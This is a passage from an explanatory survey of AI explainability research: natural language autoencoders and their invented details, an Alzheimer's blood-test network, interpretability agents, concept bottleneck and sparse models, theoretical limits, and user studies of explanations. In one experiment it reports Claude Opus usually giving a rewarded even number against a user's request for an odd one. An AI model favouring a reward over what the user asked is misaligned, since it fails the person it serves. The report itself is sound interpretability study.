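Another approach is to translate the activations themselves into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic did this with two language models, which both start as copies of the model they are meant to explain. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single point in the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives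 only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations.

Nobody knows in advance what the right description is, so the researchers score the verbaliser by how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the list of original activations, ĥ is the rebuilt list, h̄ is the average list, and E means the average over many examples. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing h̄.

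The toy network that rated two borrowers shows how the score works. Its two neurons had activations of 1.5 and 0 for the first borrower, and 0 and 1.25 for the second, so their averages are 0.75 and 0.625. Suppose the verbaliser describes the first borrower's activations as "many missed payments, low income", and the reconstructor turns this into 1.2 and 0.3. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while guessing the averages would give an error of about 0.95. If the second borrower's error is also 0.18, the variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.95, or about 0.81.

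The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Each reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it misses whatever the model represents only in other layers.

These descriptions can contain information that a user would not get by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays themselves. The same was true when it had to identify bloggers' ages and the period when a book was written.

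### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether a description is related to what the model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that Haiku had planned to end with "rabbit", this time using Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the autoencoder's description of Opus's activations already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activations at the line break.

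Opus originally ended the couplet with "a starving rabbit". After the edit, one version ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something that influenced the poem.

Another experiment partly answers the possible objection that adding anything mouse-like to the activations would make the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers gave Opus a prompt in which even numbers would earn a reward but the user asked for an odd number, and Opus usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The setting was fragile, however, and the team could not reproduce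 the original behaviour in the public version of Opus.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited activations affected the answer, but point out that this does not establish what the activations represented. The activations could have represented a belief about the reward, the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the edit would have had the same effect in each case.

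### Invented details

The main fault of natural language autoencoders is that their descriptions contain invented details. For the rabbit couplet, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for the general public, uses this example to warn that descriptions can be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that false claims about the text were common for the Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured such claims in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had another AI model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the original model had read.

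| Model explained | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description these claims fill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The count includes any claim that the text neither states nor rules out, so not all of these claims are false. Still, a sentence that a lay reader picked at random would more likely than not lack support in the text.

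Yet the same descriptions were informative enough that a judge given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One example shows how both results can be true. The text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", and the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but the description is right that the text gives somebody's real name.

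This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes. They found that claims about the general subject were more often true than details such as names and quotations. For example, when describing a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more reliable than claims that appeared once.

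### Why a good score can go with a false description

Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activations, and a false detail can help. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history, which is close to the correct subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the rebuilt activations the most, but removing false claims on a related subject worsened them more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

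Other false claims do not lower the score. Suppose the verbaliser describes the first borrower as having "many missed payments and a low income, because he lost his job". The toy network has no information about jobs, but if the reconstructor still produces 1.2 and 0.3, the score stays at 0.81 and training does not remove the invented reason.

Šekrst and Geld's central criticism is that a description can identify a set of activations without explaining what they do, just as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas but doesn't explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a researcher named Chalnev tested a closely related method, and its descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions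 were good.

The training goal doesn't require readable English. The Anthropic team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores went up.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the false claims worse. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the score improved. They then changed the reward so that it accounted for the whole range of activations that could fit a description. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 77.8 to 60.8 percent, with little loss of useful information.

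Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague and hedged, since a verbaliser can avoid mistakes by claiming very little. The reward also covered only claims that a judge could check, which leaves out claims about the model's own reasons because nobody can look up whether they are true.

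Even an accurate description may not include a reason for the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent access to an autoencoder and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better than one that had only the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the link was real. For the mistake about random numbers, a description might mention both "max" and a range of numbers without stating that one led to the other.

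Anthropic's announcement has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that people who read only such accounts will treat the descriptions as testimony. In the same announcement, Anthropic advises readers to look for themes and confirm findings by other methods. Lay people can try the autoencoders for several open models on a public website, but they have no easy way to check the results with other methods.

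### What a reader can infer from each kind

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can end her "binding lease" early, and it answers that the lease has no exit clause. When she asks why, it says it checked all 12 clauses and none of them lets her leave. She now knows what would justify the answer, and she can read the clauses herself. She can't infer that the model went through them one by one, because Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was just as fluent and didn't match how it did the addition. The reply may help her guess what the chatbot would write about a similar lease, though in Mayne's tests about one explanation in 14 from the leading models was badly misleading.

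If the chatbot had written reasoning text before answering, she could look for the step where it went wrong. It might have quoted clause 7 and misread "may terminate" as "may not terminate". That would be a likely cause of the wrong answer, particularly if the lease was too long and complicated for the model to assess without writing out its reasoning. But her use of the word "binding" could also have affected the answer, even if the text doesn't mention it.

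An autoencoder's descriptions might mention a tenancy dispute and an expected refusal at several words in a row. A tenant reading them could reasonably believe that the model was representing those subjects there. She should ignore any landlord's name or quoted clause that isn't in her lease. She still wouldn't know why the model expected a refusal.

To find out whether the word "binding" mattered, she would do better to ask again without it, several times and in new conversations.

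## Is the obstacle a lack of effort or a real limit?

People who think that enough work will explain large networks can point to a recent medical case. Pleiades is a network with 7 billion parameters that estimates from a blood sample whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, the company that built it, did not specify which signs of the disease the network should use. In January 2026 Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published an analysis of the main clue Pleiades relies on, along with a much simpler model that uses the same clue.

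### A clue in the blood

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Some of this DNA carries chemical marks called methylation, and earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in these marks. Pleiades learned from both the DNA and the marks. According to the trade magazine GEN, it had an 89 percent success rate at detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and Prima Mente has put it into a clinical study at 15 British sites.

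Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the search for the clue, which the researchers expected to be methylation. They first trained small programs to read a fragment's properties from Pleiades's activations. The programs could recover both methylation and fragment length, but a network may represent a property without using it. The team therefore split the activations into internal features with a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the network's success, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

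The researchers then tested whether fragment length alone could identify patients. They calculated seven statistics about length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. This gave them 2,478 candidate factors but only 81 people to train on, so some factors were bound to separate patients from healthy people by luck. To remove these, they drew 100 random samples from the group and kept only the eleven factors that proved useful in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression multiplies each of the eleven by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability with the same formula as the toy lending network.

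On 25 new people, this small model had an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC measures how well a model ranks people. Pick one person with the disease and one without, at random, and it is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the person with the disease:

AUROC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and the model would have ordered about 122 correctly. AUROC is not the share of people diagnosed correctly, which also depends on the score at which a doctor treats the result as positive.

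With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the test could be excellent or barely better than a coin toss. Similar models scored 0.55 using only methylation and 0.54 using only the types of cell the DNA came from. Combining all three kinds of information gave 0.84. The combined model scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

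The researchers found that Pleiades, a network with billions of parameters, relies mainly on how long the pieces of DNA are. They had not expected this clue, yet anyone can understand it. This is good evidence that the obstacle is a lack of effort rather than a real limit.

But this global explanation doesn't show why Pleiades flagged a particular patient. A doctor can explain the 11-factor model's score for her by listing what each factor added, but that list would not explain Pleiades's score if the two models gave her different scores, which is Rudin's objection to stand-in models. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely correlate with something else that differed between the groups.

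### Can AI do the explaining?

Specialists need hours to trace a single short prompt, so work on the scale that large models require would have to be automated. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, automated one of the slowest steps, sorting the internal features in an attribution graph into groups. His program writes variations on a prompt, records which features respond to each, and groups the features that behave alike. This cut the first stage of analysis from about two hours to minutes. On five prompts, the simplified graphs carried an average of 54 percent of the influence from prompt to answer, compared with 70 percent for the full graphs. Birardi had not yet checked the groups by intervening in the model.

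AI agents can also design and run such checks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called HyVE, which observes one component of a network, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the idea by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the idea, the agent tries another.

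The team tried HyVE on 84 small networks with 163 components. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow written programs, so the correct explanations were known. One network reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its components marks each x, and another averages the marks. The team ran HyVE with four different language models:

| Measure | Best result | Worst result |
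|---|---|---|
| Components assigned to the right one of five general roles | 79% | 67% |
| Quality of the written description of each component, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks whose overall task the agent identified | 83% | 25% |

An agent that gave the most common role every time would be right for 44 percent of the components, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. A stakeholder would need the descriptions, and even the best agent's were often wrong or only partly right. The stronger agents usually began with sensible ideas but failed more often at testing them, because a test was incomplete, the code crashed, or the results were inconclusive.

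HyVE also worked on part of a real model. Khan and colleagues applied it to the components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and the best agent explained 8 of 10 correctly. But in every case the researchers told the agent which components to examine, and finding those is a large part of the work.

Grading an agent is harder when nobody knows the right answer, as is usual with real models. Researchers often compare the agent's explanations with those that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six published analyses, and its agent seemed competitive with the experts. But the agent's language model had apparently memorised at least one analysis, and it could guess others from superficial features of the task. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments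 did about as well as the agent, which made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

The experts were sometimes wrong too. One published analysis described a component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. They propose a test that needs no expert, which checks whether components that supposedly have the same function can replace one another.

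In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise the labels of single internal features. The first label for one feature was "expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing examples and counterexamples, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. Depending on the language model, a revised label scored best for 64 to 83 percent of features. But there were up to four revisions for each original label, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would score best 80 percent of the time by chance. The agent could also recognise when no label fits, which may be more useful. For example, it reported that one feature could be about either code and equations or scientific terms.

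Companies have since released stronger models than those in these tests, and newer agents would probably write better code and plan better experiments. With AI labour, proposing explanations already takes little effort, but checking them is still the bottleneck. A bank that generated thousands of plausible labels a day without checking them would not know which were faithful.

### Building the explanation in

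Aragam suggested putting the effort in before training. A concept bottleneck model does this by forcing a network to make its prediction through concepts that people can name. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a model that has to identify "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it predicts a barn swallow. The last step is a simple sum:

score for a species = Σ (strength of each concept × its weight for that species)

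Experts usually choose the concepts in advance and may choose ones that don't help with the task. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues instead took the concepts from an ordinary network that had already learned the task. They extracted its internal features, had GPT-4.1 name them and mark which pictures contained each one, and trained a new final stage that uses only those concepts. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 concepts in a model that classifies skin lesions.

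The larger cost is in accuracy. The team limited the models so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95 percent of a prediction:

| Task | Ordinary network | With about five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 76.2% | 72.2% |

For skin lesions, the difference is about 66 more mistakes in every 1,000 pictures. In return, a doctor can sometimes see why a prediction is wrong. The model classified one lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. When the researchers removed that concept, the prediction became correct. A dermatologist who knew nothing about neural networks could have looked at the picture and rejected the model's reason.

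We still can't see how the model decided that the nests were present, because the stage that detects concepts is an ordinary black box. The concepts can also carry hidden information. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in one earlier method with random words, the method remained nearly as accurate as the ordinary network while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. An explanation such as "yellow legs" would be worthless in such a model. Limiting the number of concepts reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

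Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried something similar with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can follow them. For example, one model must close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another identifies the mark, and the attention mechanism carries this information to the end of the quotation. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. On average, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

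The most convincing test involved nested lists, which need a double bracket at the end. The researchers found that the model estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. This implied that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close the list incorrectly, a mistake the researchers had not used to construct their explanation. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

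*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is far less common in ordinary models.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. A company that could train an ordinary model for $100 million would have to spend at least $10 billion on an equally capable sparse one. Each explanation also took about a day of a researcher's time, for tasks the team had chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method can't produce leading models, though it may help to explain parts of them. Aragam's suggestion is practical for classifying pictures, if users will accept more mistakes, but nobody can yet afford to build a leading chatbot this way.

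### 112 billion bits and 150 words

Amodei has written of the chance to understand AI systems before they "reach an overwhelming level of power". Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that explanations can keep up with the models. He argues that people can absorb only so much information from an explanation, so as models grow, explanations have to leave out more and more.

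Some rough numbers illustrate the problem. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, so a model the size of Pleiades takes up

7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits.

A 150-word explanation written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words holds about 13.3 bits per word, or 2,000 bits in total. The model is 56 million times larger, so summarising it in 150 words is like summarising 84,000 long novels in a paragraph. For a model ten times the size, the ratio is ten times larger, because the reader still wants 150 words.

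The ratio exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because much of a network may be redundant. Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that could do the same job. However, a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) accounts for redundancy by comparing an explanation with the shortest program that makes all of the model's predictions. Any explanation shorter than that program must get at least one of the model's predictions wrong, because otherwise it would be a shorter program that makes the same predictions.

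AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) gives much the same reason as Rudin for doubting that a paragraph could explain a language model with terabytes of parameters. It warns that a summary is most likely to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

These arguments are persuasive about whole models, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know about one prediction. Sarkar himself gives the example of an employee who says he was late because his bus was cancelled. His explanation leaves out nearly everything about him and the city, but it is still a good one because it identifies what made the difference.

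The toy lending network shows that an explanation of one prediction can be both short and exactly true. For the first borrower, the second neuron's output was zero. The same is true of any borrower whose missed payments, on the network's scale, are at least 1.5 times their income. For all of them, the network's output before the final conversion to a probability is exactly

−0.8 × income + 1.6 × missed payments − 0.12.

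For the first borrower this gives 1.0, as before. The formula omits the second neuron but is still exact for this borrower, although it would be wrong for the second.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) applies this idea to small networks that control machines. A network with n neurons of this type can have as many as 2<sup>n</sup> such formulas, each covering a different region of possible inputs, so listing them all is feasible only for tiny networks. But to explain one decision, a program needs only the formula for the region containing that input. To explain why the network didn't decide differently, the program searches the neighbouring regions. It also discards any condition that follows from the others.

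Compression is therefore a real limit on global explanations but a much weaker one on local explanations. Local explanations also need compression if the formula for one case is too long to read. In a large network, a region can have thousands of conditions, and its formula can have thousands of terms.

### Reasons that take too long to find

A short explanation may also exist but be very hard to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how long it takes to answer questions about the predictions of different kinds of model. One question asks for a set of input factors that guarantees the prediction. Their example is a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. In symbols, a set of factors S guarantees the prediction M(x) if

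M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on the factors in S.

Such a reason would be valuable to a borrower because no other fact about her could have changed the result. The paper considers models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "intractable" means that it probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

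| Question about a prediction | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Simple weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Intractable |
| Does this set of factors guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Intractable | Fast | Intractable |
| How many cases with these factors would the model accept? | Fast | Intractable | Intractable |

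Neural networks do worst overall. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction is harder for them than for decision trees, though it is intractable for both. These results rest on standard but unproven assumptions in computer science, such as that P is not equal to NP. They also show that some questions about models considered easy to interpret can be hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right way to define interpretability, and a person may find a decision tree easy to follow even when the smallest such set is hard to compute.

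Suppose that a bank's network uses 30 yes-or-no factors. To check whether five of them guarantee a refusal, a program that simply tried every combination of the other 25 would have to run the network more than 33 million times. Exact Shapley values for 30 factors would require predictions for

2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824 groups.

At a thousand groups a second, this would take more than 12 days for one applicant. With 60 factors it would take over 36 million years. Faster computers hardly help, because one twice as fast can handle only one more factor in the same time.

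In practice, the bank can avoid much of this difficulty. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be far easier to analyse. An applicant also doesn't need the explanation with the fewest possible factors, since a guarantee based on four factors is nearly as useful as one based on three.

Software can also estimate Shapley values from a simple random sample of groups. Taking four times as many samples roughly halves the error, and a few thousand runs may be enough. However, the limits set by Bilodeau's theorem apply even to exact values.

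The difficulty with counterfactual explanations is finding the easiest change that would alter the prediction. The bank can easily confirm that the applicant would get her loan if she paid off her credit cards, but it may be unable to establish that no easier change would have worked. She could spend a year paying off debt when correcting one error in her file would have been enough.

Recent methods have made guarantees more practical for somewhat larger networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) looks for a set of pixels that guarantees how a network labels a picture. It calculates an upper limit on how far a whole group of pixels could move the output, and discards the group if that limit is too small to change the label. Testing each pixel alone wouldn't be enough, because two pixels that seem unimportant separately may matter together. The calculated limit may be higher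 than the group's true effect but never lower, so the guarantee remains valid, though the explanation may include pixels that it doesn't need.

For one network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per picture, compared with 185 seconds for the best earlier method, and its explanations were slightly smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first explanations of this kind for a deeper type of image network. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

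The explanations are also hard to use. In the main tests, they averaged between 114 and 333 input values after a final step to remove unnecessary pixels. The guarantee holds only for very small changes to the other pixels, up to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. A sentence such as "These 114 pixels guarantee that the network labels the image a 7, provided none of the others changes by more than 0.05" would be true but would not help anyone decide whether to trust the label.

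### When thousands of small reasons add up

Some predictions may have no short explanation. Suppose a network reads an applicant's bank statements and picks up 10,000 small cues, each of which counts one point for or against her. The bank refuses anyone with more points against than for, so it refuses this applicant, who has 5,200 against and 4,800 for.

Reversing the decision would take a change to at least 200 cues, so no single cue made the difference. The smallest set of cues that guarantees the decision contains 5,001. A computer can find both numbers almost instantly because the model is only a sum. Nothing is secret and every step is understood, but there is still no short list of reasons. The bank could faithfully explain that slightly more cues counted against her than for her, but she couldn't do anything with that explanation.

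A prediction based on many cues can still have a short explanation. A blood sample contains millions of DNA fragments, and Pleiades combines information from many of them. The explanation is short because much of that information concerns one property, their length. If 4,000 of the cues against the applicant were gambling payments, the bank could say so in a sentence. A short explanation is difficult when the cues have nothing in common that people have a word for.

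Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. An article in AI Frontiers calls this an unproven assumption and compares networks to a driver who can't say why he chose one parking space over the next. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

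Hinton's point is a strong argument against a simple rule that covers all pictures, but a weaker one against a simple reason for a single prediction. A network may need millions of parameters to recognise pedestrians in any clothes, weather and position, and still recognise a particular pedestrian mainly by her legs. Someone could check this by covering her legs in the picture and running the network again.

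The experiments with concepts offer some indirect evidence. Five concepts per prediction were enough to keep most of the ordinary networks' accuracy, so many predictions don't need thousands of separate reasons. Accuracy on skin lesions rose when the researchers allowed more concepts, which could mean that some lesions need a longer explanation. But more concepts also let more hidden information through, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than the named concepts.

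Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They don't claim to have found such a case, and one would be hard to recognise. If a team searches for a month and finds no short explanation, there may be none, or the team may have missed it, as people missed fragment length before anyone examined Pleiades. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description, so some uncertainty will remain.

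### What more work would change

The two sides are often talking about different obstacles:

| Obstacle | What more work can do |
|---|---|
| A simple reason exists, but nobody has looked for it | Remove the obstacle |
| The network has too many parts for people to examine | Reduce it, if agents' explanations can be checked |
| The designers did not build the network to be understood | Reduce it, at a cost in accuracy or computing power |
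| Finding an exact answer takes too long | Reduce it through approximation, though the worst cases remain |
| A short summary can't match a complex model in every case | Nothing, though an explanation of one case may avoid the problem |
| One prediction rests on many unrelated cues | Nothing, beyond establishing that this is so |

Missing training data may also be a permanent obstacle. A full account of why a model relies on something includes the data it learned from, and Sarkar notes that companies may withhold or destroy this data. He compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the shape of the valley. Checking the data is also slow. He calculates that 50 people would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard training set. AI could now do much of this checking, but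 no amount of work will recover data that a company has deleted.

Even where more work would help, someone has to pay for it. A day of a specialist's time may be reasonable for a network that diagnoses thousands of patients, but no bank will pay for a day's work on every refused loan. A manager who hears that a prediction can't be explained should therefore ask what the data scientists tried. If they ran out of time, the manager has a reason to let them continue or to buy a simpler model. But they may have tested the main factors alone and in combination and found that no small group of them decides the result. That is a finding about the network, and the manager can tell the applicant so.

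## Do explanations help non-technical people understand and judge predictions?

A short, faithful explanation of a bank's prediction may still not help its customers or loan officers. Researchers have tested explanations on several thousand people. Some asked people whether they felt they understood or trusted a prediction. Others tested them with questions that had right answers, or gave them a model that was sometimes wrong and recorded when they followed its predictions. The difference matters because people can feel better informed after an explanation while their decisions stay the same or get worse.

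### Feeling that one understands

In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that SHAP, LIME and similar methods produce (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026). The charts explained predictions on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person rated every chart twice, once on its own and once beside a text about it by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Some people saw the charts without the texts first, and others saw them with the texts first.

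On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the prediction averaged 3.76 without the text and 4.01 with it. The estimated gains were 0.35 points for understanding and 0.26 for trust. Dividing these gains by the standard deviation of people's individual changes (a measure of how much the changes varied) gives 0.47 and 0.39, which statisticians usually regard as small to medium effects.

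About 0.24 points of the gain in trust was associated with people feeling that they understood more. Truss and colleagues accept that people may really have understood more, or that a fluent text may only have convinced them that they did. The study did not test what people had understood or whether they could recognise a wrong prediction.

Trust may also have risen because the texts included claims about accuracy. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present each chart as a decision support tool and to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the original research. Its text about the circuit board included the claim that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after reading this without knowing any more about how the model had made it, and the circuit board was one of the two cases where trust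 rose most. The participants also weren't typical lay people, since 59 percent said they used explanation tools at least once a week. Those who used such tools less gained more from the texts, which is mildly encouraging for people who rarely or never use them.

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) asked 21 volunteers about explanations of how a network had labelled eight photographs. Their program finds the internal features that contributed most to a label, and a language model names the features and summarises their roles. The volunteers agreed in 75 percent of answers that the summary helped them understand the prediction, but in only 33 percent that it was more helpful than the separate descriptions it was based on.

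Such ratings can establish little, as one of the program's explanations shows. In a picture of a cheeseburger, a feature that the language model had named "wooden cylindrical objects" was active on the French fries. The explanation was that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers, so they supported the label. That may be right, but a reader who finds it reasonable cannot check whether the network works that way. Neither this survey nor the experiment by Truss and colleagues is evidence that explanations improved anyone's judgement of a prediction.

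### Tested understanding

In a small study, people's ratings of their own understanding did not match their test results. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, explained to 39 people why a neural network had refused a loan. Sixteen saw LIME's output as a table of nine factors, each with a number of up to 19 decimal places. The other 23 read the same information as a few paragraphs of text.

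| What the researchers measured | Table of numbers | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Score for identifying factors in the applicant's favour, from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Score for identifying factors against the applicant | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Score for naming the most influential factor | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Agreement that the decision was close (the right answer is 1) | 2.00 | 1.30 |

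People who read the text felt they understood the refusal better, but they were much worse at identifying what had counted in the applicant's favour. They were better at recognising that the decision had not been close, perhaps because the text put the influence towards refusal at 81 percent and towards approval at 19. The differences in identifying the most influential factor and the factors against the applicant could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't settle whether text is better than a table, because it covered only one loan and had few participants, most of them men with university degrees. But it gives banks good reason not to rely on customers' own ratings of how well they understood a letter.

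Forrest and colleagues deliberately chose a case where the network refused an applicant who was classed as creditworthy in the original data. They later suggested that a better question for participants would have been whether the applicant should challenge the refusal.

Predicting what a model will do is a harder test of understanding than repeating its reasons. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used this test in the first of four experiments, which together involved 3,800 lay people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two factors or eight, and whether participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

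The two-factor formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Among the 1,250 people in the first experiment, those who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even the people who saw no formula.

### Following a model when it is right and catching it when it is wrong

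Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy it. But those who saw the two-factor formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-factor model as a black box, although in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

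The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it ignored the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't, even though they had the information needed to spot the mistake. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

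A loan officer working with a network should make better decisions than either would alone, or the bank could do without one of them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier experiments that favoured explanations had not met this standard. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with help from an AI and its explanations. The help moved people closer to the AI's answers, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 87.0 percent of the time.

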